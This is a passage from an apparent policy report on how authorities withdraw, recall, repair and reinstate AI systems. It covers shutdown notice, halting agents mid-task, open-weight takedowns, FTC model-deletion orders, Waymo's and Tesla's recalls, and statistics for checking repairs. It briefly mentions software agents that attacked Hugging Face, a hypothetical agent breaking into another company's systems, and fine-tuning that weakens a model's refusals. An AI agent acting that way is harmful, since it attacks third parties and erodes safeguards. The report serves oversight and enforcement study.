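When a developer withdraws a model, firms that have built products on it need notice and a replacement. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice of ordinary retirements, but the shutdown on 12 June came less than five hours after the government's letter.

The developer can warn its direct customers but often doesn't know who those customers sell to. In the welfare case, the developer of the model that reads medical certificates would write to the software company, which would have to tell the agency. If the software company rents the model through a cloud platform, the warning also has to pass through the cloud provider.

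Many products switch to another model automatically when the first stops responding. That keeps the service running, but the replacement may read certificates from small clinics worse than the original did, and the agency may not notice the switch. The software company could choose a substitute in advance and test it on several hundred real certificates. This costs money every time either model changes, so small firms will be tempted to skip it.

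Swapping the model may also count as a substantial modification under the AI Act, in which case a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment. A firm that quickly replaces its supplier's withdrawn model could therefore break the rules itself. If the danger is low enough to allow a delay, an authority can avoid this by letting existing products use the old model for a few more weeks while closing it to new ones.

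Downstream firms can also face the problem of establishing their users' nationality. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for doing so. A company with such controls might keep its American users during a similar order, but it would have to check every user's nationality.

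### Agents in the middle of a task

An agent does a job in many steps, so a sudden stop can leave the job half done. Suppose the welfare agency has agents move 40,000 benefit records to a new payment system. For each person, an agent cancels the old payment and then sets up the new one. If somebody cuts off fifty agents working in parallel, up to fifty people may get no money next month. Restarting the job from the beginning could lead the agency to pay some people twice.

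The AI Act requires that a high-risk system can "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez notes that such provisions rarely specify what counts as a safe state. Programmers partly solve this problem with transactions, which group several steps so that either all of them take effect or none does. This works well inside one database, but it can't recall an email or a bank transfer that has already been sent.

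An orderly stop would go roughly like this:

1. The operator gives the agents no new tasks.
2. Each agent finishes or reverses the step it is on.
3. The operator cancels the agents' passwords and access keys.
4. Staff look for actions scheduled for later and for other agents that these agents started.
5. Staff compare the records with what should have happened and repair the differences.

If an agent is breaking into another company's systems, the operator should cancel its keys first, because the agent should not finish the job. In the benefit records case, cancelling the keys first would prevent the agents from undoing their half-finished steps. The operator has to judge quickly which kind of case it is. A programmed stop can also be the wrong response, as when the Cruise taxi in San Francisco pulled over with a woman underneath it.

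Perez had two language models classify more than 1,200 incidents of harm from AI, and the models found no stop in about 80 per cent of them. The missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and social harms, but mostly technical for physical harms and agents, which suggests that new legal powers alone would achieve less in those last two categories. The proportions are rough because the labels come from models reading published accounts.

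### Copies on customers' machines

Some customers run a system on their own computers, often to keep sensitive data in the building. A hospital, for example, might run X-ray analysis software on a server with no internet connection. The provider can repair or disable such a copy remotely only if it built in a way to do so and the copy still connects to the provider.

One method is a licence that expires unless the software checks in with the provider. If copies check in every 30 days, on dates spread evenly over the month, half of them will still be running 15 days after the provider stops renewing licences. Checking in daily would make a recall much faster, but an internet outage lasting more than a day could then disable working software that reads X-rays.

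A recall that depends on owners to act can recover most devices but still miss some. In 2016 Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 because the batteries caught fire. By December, after refunds, repeated warnings and a ban on carrying the phone on aircraft, US owners had returned about 93 per cent of the phones, leaving some 130,000 unreturned. Samsung then issued an update that stopped the remaining phones from charging. The mobile network Verizon at first refused to send it out, because customers travelling over Christmas might be unable to call for help, but agreed in January.

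Customers who control the machine can also get around a block. Adobe built a cut-off date into later versions of its Flash Player, which stopped running content on 12 January 2021. South Africa's tax authority, whose online forms still needed Flash, released its own web browser to keep them working. A hospital that depends on withdrawn software might do something similar, for equally legitimate reasons.

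### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the copies. An order issued before publication is as simple as one for a hosted model. After publication, the developer can delete its own download page and platforms such as Hugging Face can remove the files, but people who already have them can keep using them offline.

In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week someone had posted them publicly, and Meta's takedown requests didn't stop them from circulating. That December, Stanford researchers reported that a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 contained images of child sexual abuse. They urged platforms to stop distributing models built on that version unless the models had safeguards. The company Runway removed the main copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging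 Face in August 2024 without explaining why, and users soon uploaded a replacement.

Removal still has some effect. Many programs fetched Stable Diffusion automatically from Runway's page and stopped working when the page disappeared, so their owners had to decide whether to look for another copy. A platform can also use a digital fingerprint of the removed file to refuse exact copies. But changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, so this check misses models that have been compressed or trained further, which people routinely do. There can be thousands of these altered versions, and each may behave differently.

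The effect of delisting a model depends on who keeps a copy. Suppose 50,000 people have downloaded a faulty model and 95 per cent delete it after a public warning, leaving 2,500 people with copies. If the fault is bias in fraud scoring, most of the harm is gone, because few users want biased scores. But if the model gives usable instructions for a weapon, anyone who downloaded it for that purpose will be among the 2,500 who kept it.

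The AI Act defines a recall by what a measure *aims* to achieve, so the developer of an open model could arguably comply by deleting the model's page, warning users and publishing a corrected version, even if old copies kept running. The authority could also act against those who use the old version in their own products, if it can find them. Altered versions are a further problem. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025, a person who alters a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and most alterations take far less.

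This is a good reason to offer a powerful model as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights, since faults that emerge in that time can still be corrected everywhere. But open weights have the advantage that a company running a downloaded model on 12 June 2026 could not lose it because of a letter sent to someone else.

### Orders to delete a model

An authority can also require a company to destroy a model. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used this remedy mainly against companies that collected training data unlawfully, so that they don't keep the benefit of that data. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested data from Facebook users.

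In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company turned on face recognition by default for most users, although it had told them they would have to opt in, and that it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts after promising to delete them. Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop face recognition software, which it sold under the name Paravision.

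The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the numerical descriptions of faces for which users had not given consent, and to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with the biometric data of Ever users, whether or not those users had consented. The company had to file a statement for each deletion, sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that the law required it to preserve, such as evidence for a lawsuit, but had to list that material and delete it once the requirement ended.

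The second case concerned Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters and, according to the FTC, wrongly flagged many customers. Rite Aid agreed to settle in December 2023, and a judge approved the settlement in February 2024. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years. It also gave the company 45 days to delete the images and everything derived from them, including models, and, as in the first case, required it to swear that it had done so.

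Rite Aid also had 60 days to find every outside company that had received the material, tell it to delete the images and models, and demand written confirmation. The FTC would get copies of these instructions. But Rite Aid could only ask, and a supplier that had mixed the images into a larger product would have had good commercial reasons to delay its reply.

Outsiders can hardly verify that a company has deleted a model. A model is a set of files, which an employee can copy to a disk in minutes. An inspector can confirm that the files are gone from the servers the company shows her, but she can't rule out copies elsewhere. Testing the company's next product doesn't reveal whether it still uses the old model, because a new model trained on lawful photos may recognise the same faces. The company could also have trained the new model on the old one's answers. Tests for whether a model learned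 from a particular picture give only probabilities.

The FTC did reserve some means of checking. It could require Everalbum to produce further sworn reports and records within ten days, interview willing employees, and pose as a customer. Training records would help most, because building a replacement from clean data leaves invoices and logs. If a company had a new model but no such records, that would be grounds for suspicion. Requiring an oath also makes lying riskier for the person who signs, particularly if former employees know the truth.

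Everalbum's successor said it had deleted the data and models by the time the settlement became final, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. It had also said that its latest product, from September 2020, used no data from Ever users. If so, the deletion removed a model that the company no longer needed. For a general-purpose model, the words "in whole or in part" could mean deleting a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train because one dataset among thousands was unlawful. A regulator would probably hesitate to order that.

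Since 2025 the FTC has been moving away from the remedy. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 required the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change those that "unduly burden AI innovation". *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes how, in December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. That order had banned a service and did not require Rytr to delete a model, but the decision shows that even a settled restriction can be lifted when policy changes. In the newer AI cases that DiResta describes, the FTC mostly banned false claims and demanded money.

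In March 2026 FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule out any option. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that the FTC did not require deletion in a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match released the same day, or in a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data. Such remedies had been common under the previous chair, Lina Khan.

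### What users lose

A withdrawal also takes the system away from people it was helping. In the June case, the partners using Mythos 5 to find and repair security flaws lost it for two weeks. The damage to Fable's customers was probably limited because the model had been on sale for only three days, too short a time for many firms to rebuild their products around it. The same order a year later would have disrupted far more customers.

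Suppose the welfare agency can process 500 claims a day with the screening product and 300 without it. If the official takes the product out of use for 30 working days, 6,000 claims will pile up. Leaving it in use would cause 600 more wrongful refusals. Which is worse depends on how long the delays last and how many applicants can pay their rent while they wait. The agency could avoid much of this harm by approving claims without a fraud check for those six weeks and accepting some losses to forgery.

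Some users also become attached to a system. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Soon afterwards users in many countries found that their companions no longer responded to romantic or sexual messages. It isn't clear how far the order prompted the change. Many users described something close to bereavement, and moderators of their online forum posted suicide prevention contacts. In March the company restored the old behaviour for users who had joined before February.

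Withdrawing a companion service would be less distressing if the provider closed it to new users first and gave existing users notice and a way to save their conversations. But this also leaves the most attached users exposed to the fault for longer. If a chatbot encourages self-harm, it seems better to stop it immediately and have human support available.

### Providers abroad

The US government was able to withdraw Fable worldwide because Anthropic is an American company with its staff and assets in the US. Customers in Europe lost the model even though their own authorities had no part in the decision. A European authority lacks this leverage over a provider with no office, staff or money in the EU.

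The AI Act requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU if they offer high-risk systems or most general-purpose models. The representative keeps documents and answers the authorities' questions, but usually can't switch off the system or model. Developers of open models without systemic risk don't need a representative.

A determined provider can resist a foreign regulator's order. The American company Clearview AI built a face search engine from billions of pictures on the internet. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million and ordered it to stop its violations, with further penalties if it didn't. Clearview answered that it had no place of business in the Netherlands or the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. The authority said it would look into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible, which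 would matter whenever they travelled to Europe.

Authorities can also turn to companies within their reach, such as app stores, cloud hosts and internet providers. EU market surveillance law lets an authority require that access to a website be restricted when a serious risk remains and nothing else works. Such blocks stop casual users better than determined ones, who can disguise their location.

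A foreign provider may cooperate if it wants access to the market. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot app in South Korea after the privacy regulator raised concerns. Downloads resumed in April after the company revised its privacy terms. People who already had the app could still use it during the suspension.

DeepSeek, by contrast, told the Italian data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. By the time the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January 2025, the app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January, so an Italian company could still download the model and run it on its own servers without sending any data to China.

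## Checking the repair and letting the system return

Even a provider that controls every copy of a system can carry out an order in full without fixing the fault. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns all its cars and can update their software remotely. By 17 November 2025 it had installed a repair in every car that might drive past a stopped school bus. A year later the US vehicle regulator, NHTSA, reported that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after that date.

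Authorities usually order a company to take a specific step, such as installing an update by a certain date, because they can easily check whether it has done so. Under US law, for instance, vehicle manufacturers must report every quarter how many recalled vehicles they have repaired. Waymo had repaired all of its recalled cars before it filed the recall, but somebody still has to measure how the cars behave on the road to learn whether they now stop for school buses.

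### Four ways to repair a learned system

In conventional software, a programmer can often find the faulty line and rewrite it. A learned system's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that were adjusted together in training, and engineers can rarely tell which of them make the welfare agency's product rate small clinics as less trustworthy. So companies mostly add controls around the system or retrain it.

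| Repair | How it works | Usual speed | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | A separate program blocks certain requests or answers | Days to weeks | Everything the model could do before, for anyone who gets past the filter |
| Changed instructions | The provider rewrites the text that the model receives with every task | Hours | The underlying tendency, which may return in long or unusual conversations |
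| Further training | The provider trains the model on examples of the right behaviour | Weeks to months | Possibly the old behaviour, in situations unlike the examples |
| Narrower use | The provider stops using the system where it fails | Hours | The whole fault, if anyone uses the system outside the new limits |

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) lists two more tools for biased outputs. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training data, and model editing changes selected parts of a model directly. Both avoid retraining the model from scratch. However, researchers have often recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge with a little further training, so an authority shouldn't accept unlearning as a repair until somebody has tried to reverse it.

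Further training can fix the reported cases and miss similar ones. Suppose the software company retrains its screening product on 5,000 genuine certificates from small clinics, and wrong flags on such certificates fall from 30 to 2 per cent. If the original problem was the certificates' plain layout, the model may still flag plain certificates from a large hospital, because the new examples included none from large hospitals. It may also have learned to treat any certificate from a small clinic as genuine, which forgers would soon exploit. To find either fault, the official would have to test cases that nobody had complained about.

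A repair can also damage something unrelated. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training a language model on harmless examples could weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. The check after a repair should therefore include retesting what worked before it.

Marino and Lane want software to do this checking. In their design, an automated "Inspector" looks for breaches, a "Mechanic" repairs them, and the cycle repeats until the Inspector finds no breach. They argue that human assessors can't keep up, because a system is likely to have changed by the time they finish. Checking again after every repair is sensible, but repeating the cycle until the system passes gives a faulty system more chances to pass by mistake. If an inspector passes a faulty system one time in ten, and the mechanic makes ten useless repairs, the chance of at least one wrong pass is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10),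 assuming the errors are independent. An authority can limit this problem by using fresh test cases for each attempt and asking how many attempts failed.

### Waymo and the school buses

According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its school bus fault began when an update to one part of the software affected another. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and made it drive on while the bus's red lights were flashing.

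The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers traced the fault in October, and on 30 October a company safety committee decided on an urgent update, which reached all the cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo could also have restored the release from before August, which didn't have the fault, but that would have undone any improvements in the newer release.

Waymo decided to conduct a recall only on 2 December, and filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The recall therefore documented a repair that the company had already finished. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency had opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports. The investigation may have led Waymo to act sooner, although the company's chronology doesn't mention it.

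Doubts about the repair arose almost at once. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated its software. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped or planned to. Such a pause would have protected pupils while somebody checked the repair.

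On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the last car received the update, a Waymo passed a school bus that was loading pupils in Austin, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall repair was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin district had already documented 19 violations by late November 2025, and Atlanta's public schools recorded another six.

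The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and almost a year passed between the repair and the query. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents before 17 November and 40 after it, two-thirds would have come after the repair, but the weekly rate would have fallen from about 2.2 to 0.8. The fall would be larger if measured per car, because the fleet was growing, but smaller if school holidays were excluded. Outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

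Waymo responds that it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but cars are cited only when a camera or police officer catches them, and schools were closed for much of the summer. The incidents between November and March also remain unexplained. The update may have fixed the fault described in the recall while the cars kept passing buses for another reason, such as failing to recognise the flashing lights. In that case, Waymo would have completed its recall honestly without removing the danger to children.

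### Floods, construction zones and closed lanes

In its next recall, Waymo restricted where and when its vehicles drove before it had a final repair. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The same day, the company restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It was still developing the final repair when it filed the recall for 3,791 vehicles in May (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). NHTSA noted the restriction as an interim remedy, marked the final remedy as "not supplied", and required an amended filing to describe it. This handled the restriction well, because it took effect within hours but the case stayed open.

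The freeway faults were harder to correct, and Waymo made several attempts. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reproduces the company's account of the first two. In April six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made its cars better at recognising and responding to freeway closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered construction zones by driving between the cones that marked off a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo's changes after Phoenix had not prevented this closely related failure.

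Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall in June, and began installing new software on 16 June. The update helped the cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones more weight against other hazards, and slowed a car when it might be in one. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June, and all the driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

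In early November three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another tried to get past police officers who were slowing traffic on a different freeway. From 11 November, California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesman as saying that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. He added that they had done so after the restrictions and repairs that followed the incidents in May.

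Waymo then took its cars off freeways in its other markets too, saying it wanted to "evaluate our performance", as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The DMV's order didn't require this, because the department has authority only in California. As with Cruise, the permit let the DMV act quickly, but this time it banned only freeway driving, the use that had gone wrong, and Waymo's cars could still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

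Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two more recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One concerned police officers and others directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

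The other recall, for cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, had no final repair. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the filing lists eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

The June and November recalls describe different defects, one about construction zones and one about closed lanes, but both concern the same danger to road workers. A company can complete each recall as described while its cars continue to endanger those workers. NHTSA could avoid this by having the company define the defect by its result, such as driving in a lane that a road crew has closed, whatever the cause in the software.

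### How many cars

The numbers in these cases look inconsistent mainly because they count different cars at different times.

| Date | Action | Vehicles | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | First school bus investigation | 2,000 | NHTSA's estimate of the cars with fifth-generation software |
| December 2025 | School bus recall | 3,067 | Driverless cars with the faulty releases of that software |
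| May 2026 | Flood recall | 3,791 | Driverless cars with fifth- or sixth-generation software |
| June 2026 | Construction zone recall | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars able to drive on freeways without a driver |
| 6 November 2026 | School bus recall query | 2,895 | Cars whose school bus repair NHTSA is examining |
| 19 November 2026 | Closed lane and manual traffic recalls | 4,488 | Apparently the whole driverless fleet, in each recall |

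Adding these numbers together would count most cars several times. The June figure leaves out the sixth generation but is still slightly higher than the May figure, probably because the fleet grew between the two cut-off dates. The query into the recall covers fewer cars than the recall itself, perhaps because some repaired cars have since left service.

*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) also gives the figure of 4,488. According to The Machine Record, a register of incidents with automated systems, one early press report gave 3,871 for the November recalls. This matches the figure for the June recall, so the reporter may have taken it from there.

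### Tesla's Autopilot recall

An inspector could have found a weakness in Tesla's December 2023 recall before any car drove with the update. The recall covered about two million cars, nearly all those Tesla had sold in the United States. Autopilot steers and brakes for the driver, who must still watch the road. After investigating for more than two years, NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers watching. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but sent out an update with more prominent warnings and further checks on the driver.

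In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a query into whether the update was adequate. It cited crashes involving updated cars and its own preliminary tests of those cars. It also noted that part of the remedy worked only if the owner switched it on, and that drivers could easily reverse it. The following month it told Tesla it had identified 20 crashes involving updated cars.

The optional setting is better evidence that the update failed than the twenty crashes are, because two million cars will have some crashes under any version. The drivers who most needed supervision were probably the least likely to turn the setting on, and NHTSA could have seen this from the design without waiting for crashes. An authority should therefore ask for a description of the repair before it goes out and check whether users could avoid or undo it.

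### How many trips without a recurrence

Other repairs can prove themselves only in use, and for a rare fault this takes a long time. Suppose a fault occurred 10 times in a million trips before the repair. If the repair did nothing, the chance of 100,000 trips without a recurrence is still about 37 per cent. For 300,000 trips, it falls to about 5 per cent:

(1 − 10/1,000,000)^300,000 ≈ 0.05

After about 300,000 trips without a recurrence, the authority can rule out an unchanged fault rate with the usual 95 per cent confidence. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day would take about a month to complete that many. If the fault recurs once, the fleet needs about 474,000 trips in total to reach the same confidence.

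Passing this test shows only that the repair probably had some effect. If the repair only halves the rate, the fleet still has a 22 per cent chance of completing 300,000 trips without a recurrence. The figure of 10 in a million is also uncertain, because ten observed events are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 in a million. At 5 in a million, the fleet would need 600,000 trips for an equivalent test.

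The trips also have to include the situation in which the fault occurred. If a robotaxi encounters a stopped school bus on one in 200 trips in term time, 300,000 trips will include about 1,500 encounters. The same number of trips in the school holidays will include almost none, so it is better to count the encounters directly.

In the welfare case the official could finish much sooner, because the original error rate of 30 per cent was high. If the repaired product wrongly flags only two of 100 new claims from small clinics, the rate can't plausibly still be 30 per cent. She would still have to test claims from other clinics and forged certificates to make sure that the repair hadn't caused new errors there.

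For rare faults, engineers can collect evidence faster by replaying recorded encounters through the new software or staging them on a test track. Waymo could run its 12 cited school bus encounters in a simulator in a day. But its engineers used those cases to understand the fault, so passing them shows little about how the software will handle new encounters. Tests that vary the lighting, the traffic and the position of the bus are more useful, and an outsider should choose some of them.

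### When a repair needs fresh approval

The AI Act can itself delay a repair, because it requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Retraining the screening product to correct an unexpected bias could easily qualify. The software company can do the new assessment itself, so the delay might be a few weeks. For an AI medical device that needs an outside body's approval, the delay could be many months.

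This fits badly with the Act's duty to correct a faulty system immediately. The company can meet both requirements by switching off the faulty function at once and bringing it back after the assessment, but users go without it in the meantime. Restoring the previous version is usually quicker, because that version has already been assessed. It's unclear whether a change that only restores compliance "affects" compliance, so a cautious company will wait for an assessment that a hurried one will assume it doesn't need. Guidance from the Commission on urgent repairs would help both.

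The requirement still has a purpose. The update that made Waymo's cars pass school buses was meant as an improvement, and an assessor who had to examine it could at least have asked how it affected other parts of the software.

The United States has a partial solution for medical devices. In December 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises such devices, to approve planned changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application, which describes the changes, explains how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

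Suppose a program detects strokes on brain scans. Its manufacturer plans to retrain it whenever hospitals adopt a new type of scanner, test each new version on 1,000 scans not used in training, and release that version only if it finds at least 90 per cent of the strokes. When a hospital reports that the program is missing strokes on its new scanner, the company can retrain it, run the agreed test and send out the repair. Without the plan, the company might first need a new FDA clearance, for which the agency's usual target is 90 days of review.

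Similarly, under the AI Act, if a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. Both approaches work best for faults that somebody expected. If the stroke program fails in patients with a certain implant, and the plan doesn't cover implants, the repair may still need its own approval. Companies could write very broad plans to avoid this, but a regulator couldn't meaningfully assess a plan that allows any change.

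Some AI medical devices need repairs, often soon after they reach the market. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues reported in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA had been recalled a total of 182 times. That is about three recalls per recalled device, so the first repair is often not the last, though some of these recalls may concern the same fault in different versions. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The figures leave out unnoticed faults, which are a particular danger with software whose mistakes look like ordinary diagnoses.

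### What a rule for return should state

The DMV will lift Waymo's freeway ban when the company shows that its corrective action works. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This is more specific than the "appropriate action" it demanded of Cruise, but the department still needs to put a number on "reliably".

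A sound rule would first say who does the testing. Waymo knows its software best and could run most of the tests, but the DMV, or a tester the DMV appoints, should choose some of the cases and keep them secret until the day of the test. On a closed track, for example, a road crew could arrange cones, signs and vehicles in ways the company hasn't seen.

The rule should also specify the software version and the pass mark before the tests begin. If the cars enter none of 300 varied closures, the DMV can be 95 per cent confident that they would enter fewer than about 1 in 100 closures of that kind. The tests should measure unnecessary braking too, because a car that brakes hard for every stray cone is dangerous on a freeway. The FAA's conditions for the 737 MAX were similarly broad, covering wiring and pilot training as well as the faulty software.

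No test of this size can exclude a rare fault, so the return has to be gradual, as it was for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Waymo might start with a few freeways and report every entry into a closed lane within a day, with an automatic pause after a second one. A slow start gives people time to react to the first failure before there are many more, though it doesn't reduce the number of trips needed to show that the repair works. The monitoring should end after a set number of encounters with closed lanes, rather than on a set date, and each later software release should have to pass the same tests.

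The authority needs a deadline as well, and the DMV hasn't set one for its review. Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure isn't specific to freeways, but if it roughly holds there, every month of unnecessary delay puts passengers into more dangerous cars. The DMV could promise a decision within, say, 30 days of receiving complete test results, and explain any refusal in enough detail for Waymo's engineers to act on it.

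## How often enforcement has worked and whether fines deter

The Waymo, Cruise and ChatGPT cases are well documented largely because a regulator acted against them. They are therefore a poor guide to what usually happens when an AI system does harm. Public incident databases give a broader picture because they include many cases in which no authority acted.

### What stopped harmful systems

Perez made the most detailed count, using the 1,480 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of May 2026, which go back to 2003. He developed his coding rules on 80 of them. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. For each incident, they coded whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible.

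The models agreed on 91 per cent of incidents for the first question, 80 per cent for the second and 60 per cent for the third. These rates are inflated because most incidents involve no stop, so two coders who usually answer "no stop" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. The models scored 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. For the second question, this implies that chance alone would have produced about 63 per cent agreement.

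Perez settled the models' disagreements using rules he had set in advance, and personally decided those involving physical harm or AI agents. He also rechecked 24 incidents, mostly hard ones, on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

AI was incidental to the harm in 187 of the 1,400 incidents. Nothing stopped the system in 972 (80 per cent) of the remaining 1,213. The other 241 break down as follows.

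| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of all 1,213 |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 6.3% |
| An order from an agency or government | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 2.6% |

Agencies and courts together stopped 99 systems, about 8 per cent of the total. This is the closest available figure to a success rate for enforcement, but it is rough. Some of the orders, such as the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, did not depend on a breach, and some companies may have withdrawn a product because they expected an order. For example, Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in March 2018 as a private decision, but Uber suspended them after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the state's governor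 barred it from testing there a week later.

Perez also defines a stop strictly. Somebody has to interrupt the system, so an apology, a later patch or a lawsuit doesn't count, and neither does a withdrawal after the harm is complete. When a security robot hit a small child in a California shopping mall in 2016, it kept patrolling, and the mall took its robots out of use within days. Perez codes this case as no stop. Uber's suspension also came after the harm, so it's hard to see why he counts it as a stop.

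### Missing powers and missing switches

Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, either the legal authority to stop the system was missing (506 cases) or the technology was (126 cases).

Legal authority was the gap in 92 per cent of these cases when the harm was economic, but in only 20 per cent when it was physical. The figure was 87 per cent for systems that only produce an output and 14 per cent for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision.

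The figures for agentic systems provide little information about software agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. Of the 30 agentic cases that lacked the technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. The database snapshot also predates the attack.

Perez warns that the split between legal and technical gaps is one of his less certain findings, partly because he has no figure for how often the models agreed on it. The split also depends heavily on one coding rule. He coded harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap because he judged that the main thing missing was a duty to remove it, but a reader could equally say that nobody has a reliable way to screen such content before it appears. If all 236 legal gaps involving informational harm were counted as technical instead, the legal share would fall from 80 to 43 per cent,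 though that is an extreme assumption because many of those cases do not involve deepfakes.

It can also be hard to tell a missing power from an unused one. Perez's main example of a legal gap is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that its errors fell more heavily on black defendants. Wisconsin's Supreme Court heard a challenge to the program that year and allowed its use at sentencing, with warnings. Arguably, the court had the power to stop COMPAS in Wisconsin and chose not to.

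Perez also acknowledges that the database leaves out most faults that companies fix quietly, so the true share of dangerous systems that get stopped could be well above 20 per cent.

### Why another study found recalls in most incidents

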